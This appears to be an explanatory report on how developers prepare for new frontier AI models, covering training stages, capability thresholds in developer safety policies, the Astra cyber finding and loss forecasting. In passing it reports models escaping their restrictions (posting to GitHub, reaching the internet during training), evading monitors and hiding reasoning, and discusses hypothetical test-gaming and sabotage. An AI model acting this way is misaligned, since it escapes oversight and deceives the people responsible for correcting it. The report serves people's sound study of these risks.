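# Preparing and Securing the Next Generation of Frontier AI Models

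## What a new model generation is and what has to be ready for it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities are at or near the highest any developer has reached. It can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such models, and each regularly replaces its best model with a more capable one. Preparing for the next generation means predicting what the new model will be able to do, and putting protections suited to those abilities in place, before the company trains it, uses it or sells access to it.

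Interest in the early part of that sequence has grown quickly. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that risks now emerge during development itself and that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

### The stages of training

A frontier model is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for example to remove its refusals.

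Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train, test, run or monitor models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) divides development into stages, which often overlap. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer begins pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

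Post-training makes the base model useful. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL), which is now a very important part. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can check the answers in mathematics and programming, so the developer can run this process at large scale. Many of the tasks involve tools, and the model therefore runs code and works with other software during training.

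Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each is a complete, runnable model. Developers use checkpoints to recover from hardware failures and monitor training, and have started to use them in safety work. OpenAI has suggested letting checkpoints from frontier runs attack its own training systems to find weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It has also agreed to give checkpoints to four outside assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

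Developers usually deploy a model in two steps. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before the public hears of it. The second is release, which gives outsiders access. Most leading American developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for download and cannot recall them afterward.

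A scale-up is the step to a new model that the developer trains with much more compute or better methods and expects to be more capable. It does not require a bigger network. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. A company can therefore produce a new generation by running far more RL on a base model it already has, and a rule that covered only pretraining would not apply to that step.

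### Four decision points

A developer commits to a new model generation in four steps: pretraining, a large RL run, internal deployment and release. Before each step, the developer's managers, a regulator or an outside critic can ask whether preparation is complete.

Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the developer can offer only plans and forecasts. These can be quite specific. In 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, set out what a company could state at that stage:

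- the expected start and end dates of training, and the compute in FLOP
- what the training data contain, for instance whether they include biological sequences
- the expected level of capability, and whether it comes near a risk threshold
- the physical, personnel and computer security around the run
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Some of these figures can be checked against one another, because researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. A company that announced an enormous training run but only a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield expects the reporting to add little work, since a company needs this information to plan the run anyway, but accepts that dates and compute could help competitors and that security details could help attackers.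 Some of the information would go only to governments.

When a large RL run begins, the base model already exists and is about to practise using tools. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was training and testing at smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of the model's alignment. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. This is stricter than requiring documentation only before a run starts, because a developer can stop a run and resume it from a checkpoint, so the requirement can apply several times within one run.

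Internal deployment involves no customers, but it gives a model real work, which brings wider access. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployment of an unreleased model built for long autonomous tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions and once posted to public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions confined it to the messaging service Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed deployment on a limited scale. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment and another before reaching outside users.

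Developers' safety practices are most settled at the release stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployed models, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

Besides convenience, one reason for that pattern is that earlier decisions rest on less evidence. A developer can run every test it has on a finished model, while a forecast made before pretraining may be wrong, and Belfield grants that surprises happen even in well-planned runs. So it makes sense to ask for different things at different points. For example, suppose a company plans a model called Heron 2, with ten times the training compute of Heron 1, and expects it to be much better at finding flaws in software.

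| Date in 2027 | Step | What must exist by that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Pretraining starts | A forecast of Heron 2's abilities and of the thresholds it may cross; protection for the weights that fits the forecast; reserved time with testers inside and outside the company |
| 15 June | Large RL run starts | Test results from the pretrained checkpoint; a training environment that a team of attackers has failed to escape; monitoring, with someone on call who can stop the run; a written argument that these measures suffice |
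| 1 September | Internal deployment starts | Test results from RL checkpoints, including evidence of alignment; limits on the systems Heron 2 can reach; logs of staff use, and rules on who may use versions without refusals |
| 1 November | Release | Tests of the finished model, some of them by outsiders; safeguards against misuse by customers; a way to restrict or withdraw access |

The work has to begin well before these dates. If better protection for the weights takes nine months to build, the company must start by 1 June 2026, when Heron 2 is still a plan. If outside testers need ten weeks before release, they must start on 23 August with an RL checkpoint, because the finished model does not exist yet.

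Suppose the company skips the forecast and learns from its final tests on 20 October that Heron 2 can break into well-defended networks. By then, copies of the weights have sat for more than seven months on servers secured for a weaker model, and employees have been using Heron 2 for seven weeks.

### Safety, security and alignment

People often use "safety", "security" and "alignment" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making an AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values.

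Even specialists use some terms inconsistently. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" may refer to defence against hackers or to the national security effects of AI. "Alignment" may mean alignment with one user or with the values of society. For preparation, the narrower sense of security is more useful, which is keeping intruders away from the model, its weights and the machines that hold them.

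Heron 2 could fail in any of these respects without failing in the others. If a spy copies the weights of a well-behaved Heron 2, that is a security failure. If Heron 2 disables a test because that earns it a higher score, it is misaligned, however well the company guards its weights. It could do what its designers intended and still hurt someone, because they intended something unwise or overlooked how customers would use it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that alignment is neither sufficient for safety nor a subset of it.

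These differences affect which protection a developer can rely on. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed environments that restrict what a model can reach. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment.

### Preparation and repair

Developers repair a fault after someone has seen it in an existing model, for example by blocking a trick that users have found or closing the security hole through which a model escaped. They prepare for a new model before anyone has seen its faults, so they have to rely on forecasts, tests of earlier checkpoints and some margin for error.

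OpenAI was doing repair when it fixed the weaknesses that its long-running model had exploited, and preparation when it held back its largest RL run until it had more evidence. A rough test for preparation is whether the work would still be necessary if the company withdrew its current model tomorrow. Some work is both, such as the changes OpenAI made in the summer of 2026, when it paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Those changes covered the models then in training, and later models will presumably train behind the same barriers.

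The distinction matters when judging a developer's readiness. A company can spend heavily on safety but put nearly all of the money into fixing products already on sale, which does little to prepare for a model with abilities those products lack.

### Why release is too late

One reason to prepare early is that weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if it is leaked or stolen, possibly before the developer has applied important safeguards. A base model that has just finished pretraining has usually had little or no training to refuse dangerous requests, and its owner cannot recall a stolen copy.

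A checkpoint from the first week of pretraining is worth little to a thief, and checkpoints become more valuable as training proceeds. But nobody knows in advance when a checkpoint will become worth stealing, and rebuilding security during a run is slow and expensive, so in practice the sensible deadline for having security in place is the start of the run. OpenAI reported great cost and delays when it raised its security standards in 2026, with many workloads still paused until it could move them to safer systems.

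Second, a model can act while the developer is still training it. This happens mainly during RL and testing, where the model runs code, since in ordinary pretraining it predicts data and has no tools. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but only because it was already running.

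A model can escape or be misused while only its developer has access to it, so reviewing it only before public release is too late. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that the public never had access to the models involved in the two incidents OpenAI disclosed in one week of July 2026, one of which was a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Transformer also warned that a malicious employee could misuse a version without guardrails.

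Models also help to build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, so a model that quietly sabotaged experiments could affect the next generation without being released to customers. Such sabotage is so far hypothetical, unlike the escapes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also includes internal misuse, theft and harmful autonomous actions among the risks that can arise before public deployment.

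Some developers' rules already reflect this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at its highest capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release them. Outsiders have trouble checking how well such rules work because, as Bengio and colleagues note, little is publicly known about the systems that companies use internally. Release still needs a separate decision, because it exposes the model to vastly more people and because only at that point can testers examine the finished product.

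### The kinds of preparation

The work falls into six parts:

- deciding which abilities call for which safeguards
- predicting what a model will be able to do before training it
- testing the model during training and before release
- protecting the weights from theft
- containing and monitoring the model during training
- assembling the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and opening it to outside evaluators and to the law

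All six take time, staff and compute that a developer could otherwise spend making its models more capable. People therefore dispute whether a new generation should wait until its preparation is finished, and whether preparation should get a larger share of compute before models are scaled up. The researcher Jan Leike made the view that it should get a larger share prominent when he left OpenAI in May 2024.

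## Capability thresholds: which abilities call for which safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer describes in advance and ties to particular safeguards. Developers usually write it as an if-then commitment: if a model reaches ability X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer takes step Z. The company in the earlier example might decide that if Heron 2 can break into well-defended networks without human help (X), the company must encrypt the model's weights and monitor everything the model does with tools (Y) before any employee uses it (Z).

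METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been trying to write rules for risks that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. A conditional rule suits that problem because people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Anthropic also hoped that the policy would push its teams to finish safeguards on time, and that other companies and governments would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

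### Capability, compute and risk

A compute threshold depends only on how much computing power goes into a model. The company can work out from its plan when Heron 2 would cross one, and an inspector could check the figure against the company's records. But compute is a rough guide to danger, since two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do. Anthropic used compute to decide when to test a model, and the test results determined the safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version called for a full assessment whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had built up.

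A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model helps someone kill a thousand people. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on who can use it, how well the safeguards work and what attackers could do without the model. Better safeguards therefore lower the risk without changing the model's abilities. Among the policies METR compared, Meta's comes close to this approach. Meta assesses how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

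Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison use capability thresholds, probably because developers can test an ability but have almost no data on the odds of a rare catastrophe. Setting these thresholds still requires a judgement about risk. OpenAI, for example, chose its own by asking which abilities could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk.

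### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's current framework, version 2 (April 2025), covers three domains, with two levels in each. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, while a model at the Critical level opens a route that has no precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic training to create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
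| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
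| Step blocked | Release, until safeguards against misuse exist (biology and cybersecurity); large-scale internal deployment, until safeguards against misalignment exist (cybersecurity) | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

At the High level, OpenAI also requires stronger security in all three domains. For self-improvement, stronger security is the only specific requirement until a model reaches the Critical level.

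The decision starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the results and can ask for deeper study by experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not determine the outcome. A second report then covers the safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

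OpenAI tracks a domain only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria leave out any danger nobody has named and learned to measure. OpenAI keeps a list of further abilities to study, including deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, but has set no High or Critical level for them.

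OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal duties in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still applying the 2025 definitions.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The July version, 3.4, contains four thresholds:

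- a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- a model can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- staff rely heavily on AI systems that have broad access and enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that catastrophic sabotage is plausible
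- AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, with AI research itself as the main test

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly. For models that can help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, but it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly SL4, the second-highest of five levels in the research institute RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

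Anthropic can still proceed after a model crosses a threshold if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide to go ahead. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a model used only inside the company is found to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, a separate analysis is due within 30 days.

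Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track them.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff trace the main ways a model could cause severe harm and work out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.0 of the framework, which METR's December 2025 comparison covers, has levels for misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), for machine-learning research and for misalignment. A model reaches the first weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. METR lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose policies include conditions for halting both deployment and development.

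### The Astra finding of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing, having reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only outlines the evidence, without scores: internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in programming and cybersecurity, and experts had assessed the model.

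The finding set off several measures:

- OpenAI tightened security around Astra and similar models, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.
- It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
- It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity.
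- It arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and recommended security controls to outside testers.

These measures added to the backlog of paused workloads, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new systems. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. OpenAI had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

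Firmer evidence came on 1 September, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

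OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first, and automated monitors watched for unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

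It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company worked out stronger requirements over several weeks, paused the work that fell short of them and let some other work on Astra continue. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until the standard existed. It could reply that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, which does not require a halt under the framework. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI added those.

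More seriously, the standard was missing when OpenAI needed it. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but 16 months later it had not. The framework also has no level above Critical, so a future model could be far better than Astra at hacking without crossing another cyber threshold.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the most demanding if-then commitment of the large developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, published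 on 24 February, dropped that unilateral promise.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises, which depend on what competitors do. It will delay development and deployment if it is clearly ahead, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its protections are weaker than those of its close competitors and all of those competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

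Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, gave his reasons in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company had hoped its promise would lead to a treaty or legislation, but it had not. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility on the risks and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe, though it concedes there that this situation has not yet arisen.

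Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, was more concerned with its effects inside the company. He wrote that the commitments created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, with little benefit to safety. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to motivate people well, and compared people working toward them to a runner who aims for a world record and ends up slower than if he had aimed for a personal best.

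Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that the reasoning made sense on its own terms, since Anthropic does not make matters much worse by releasing a dangerous model if OpenAI is willing to release a similar one. But he thought Anthropic had abandoned the principle that developers should not build what they cannot confidently make safe. He also thought Anthropic should have written that it "will not" commit to certain practices alone, rather than that it "cannot". He concluded that voluntary commitments do not work, and hoped the episode would strengthen the case for measures that companies cannot discard.

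Anthropic's old policy changed what the company built. To comply with it, Anthropic developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put a stricter set of safeguards into effect at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it expected some requirements to be impossible for a single company to meet. We therefore don't know whether it would have kept its promise if doing so had been very expensive.

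### Rivals with weaker safeguards

OpenAI may also lower its requirements in a domain if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the release happened without comparable safeguards and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 revision divided experts and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

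The requirement to stay more protective than the rival ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company with a comparable model. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, with filters that stop 20% of dangerous requests. OpenAI could meet the requirement by stopping 40%. The limit on overall risk offers more protection, but it also weakens as conditions get worse, because once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one adds less risk than the first.

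Requirements that bind every developer would remove the need for such exceptions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed similar requirements. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a shared capability limit. These limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

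### Vague thresholds, internal pressure and lead time

Definitions like those in OpenAI's table depend on words such as "meaningful", "many" and "hardened". Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

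More precise wording has been hard to find. Anthropic now considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, reasoning that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. But under this definition, AI could be doing most of the research before anyone declares the threshold crossed.

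One workable way to handle a vague threshold is to apply the safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with its biological safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra. But uncertain findings do little to persuade outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened its case.

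The precautionary approach also depends on people inside the company admitting doubt. The more burdensome a threshold is to cross, the more reason they have to judge a model below it, as Karnofsky described. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which gives its leaders discretion there too. It also matters who does the assessing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

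The Astra case is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry, since OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding within a day and accepted weeks of delay. But a threshold that held up a model for a year would test OpenAI's judgement much more.

Abilities can also arrive faster than developers can build safeguards for them. In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by August it could not rule out Critical. Anthropic had left its higher levels largely undefined for years because it could not tell what they would need. Some requirements may be impossible for any company to meet. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that SL5, the top level of weight security, is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

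A developer can compensate by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the safeguards take *t* years to build, work must start while the model is still a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup> below that level. With Anthropic's illustrative 9-fold annual growth and the nine months that Heron 2's maker needs to protect its weights, the margin must be 9<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.2-fold. If AI doubles the rate of progress, annual growth becomes 81-fold and the same nine months require a margin of 81<sup>0.75</sup>, or 27-fold.

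Anthropic's first policy set a margin of this type at sixfold, which would be enough in the slower case but far too small in the faster one. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not advanced enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be. Under OpenAI's framework, staff start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so the time they have depends on how early someone can forecast the crossing.

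## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

The maker of Heron 2 has to start protecting the weights nine months before pretraining, based only on a forecast of the model's abilities. Researchers can estimate quite precisely how well a planned base model will predict text, but they are much worse at estimating what a model that good will be able to do.

### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Engineers average these losses over text kept out of the training data and call the result pretraining loss.

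Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e<sup>loss</sup>, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.70 nats gives a perplexity of about 2.01, so the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.65 gives about 1.92. Many researchers call the loss "log-perplexity".

Scaling laws connect loss to compute. The podcast CoRecursive credits the classic result to Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, and his colleagues, who found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of weights. A common later version adds a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly:

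L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is compute, E is the floor, and researchers estimate A and α from small training runs. Suppose the maker of Heron 2 has these results, all from the same training method:

| Run | Compute (Heron 1 = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Larger trial | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Heron 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Heron 2 (forecast) | 10 | 0.756 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.10 and the next lowered it by 0.08, four-fifths as much. If the pattern continues, Heron 2's extra compute will lower it by another 0.064.

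The forecast holds only if the training method stays the same or improves equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 on a small run but by a factor of 4 on a run 100,000 times larger. A company that tried such a method only on small runs would barely notice the benefit and so underestimate its full-size model's abilities.

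### From loss to abilities

The company cannot tell from a predicted loss of 0.756 whether Heron 2 can break into a network. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and skill at hacking affects only a small part of it. The engineers' choice of text also matters, since a low loss on computer code is weak evidence of a model's knowledge of biology.

Long tasks make a model's abilities even harder to predict. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup>). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

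Forecasting scores on familiar tests is more promising. Researchers had considered it unreliable, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that a simple power law could accurately relate the training budget to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Their result applies when the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed and smaller models already show some progress on the benchmark. A developer may not have such a benchmark for an ability that no model has yet displayed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

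Training after pretraining loosens the link further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki in December by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
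| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning (RL). A forecast of a finished model's abilities therefore needs a separate estimate of how much RL will improve them.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

Pachocki's post also gave the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers rarely publish. OpenAI measured them on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little for almost three years after GPT-4. It then dropped steeply. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open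 mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year.

Two days later, METR published an analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines fit best with the breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year of models, so its exact slope is uncertain.

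One possible explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described the model it finished around March as two years of research arriving at once. gw thought METR should have treated catching up as the default explanation. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to AI doing the work, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

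thezvi doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so correcting for it would mainly alter the earlier, flatter part of the curve. There is also some evidence from Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a sharply lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than the company's best released model.

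The break is serious for a company planning its security, whatever caused it. Suppose the company's current model has a loss of 0.80 and the company expects dangerous hacking ability to appear at 0.70. It would have about four and a half years to prepare at the old rate (0.10 ÷ 0.022), but less than eight months at the new one (0.10 ÷ 0.156). Security work that takes nine months would then finish too late even if it began immediately.

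The cause matters more for the following generation, because a backlog of research can be used only once, and progress may slow again afterward. If AI is increasingly responsible for the progress, the loss could fall even faster, and Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### The record of ability forecasts

Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It first estimated that this length doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that it has more recently doubled roughly every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year.

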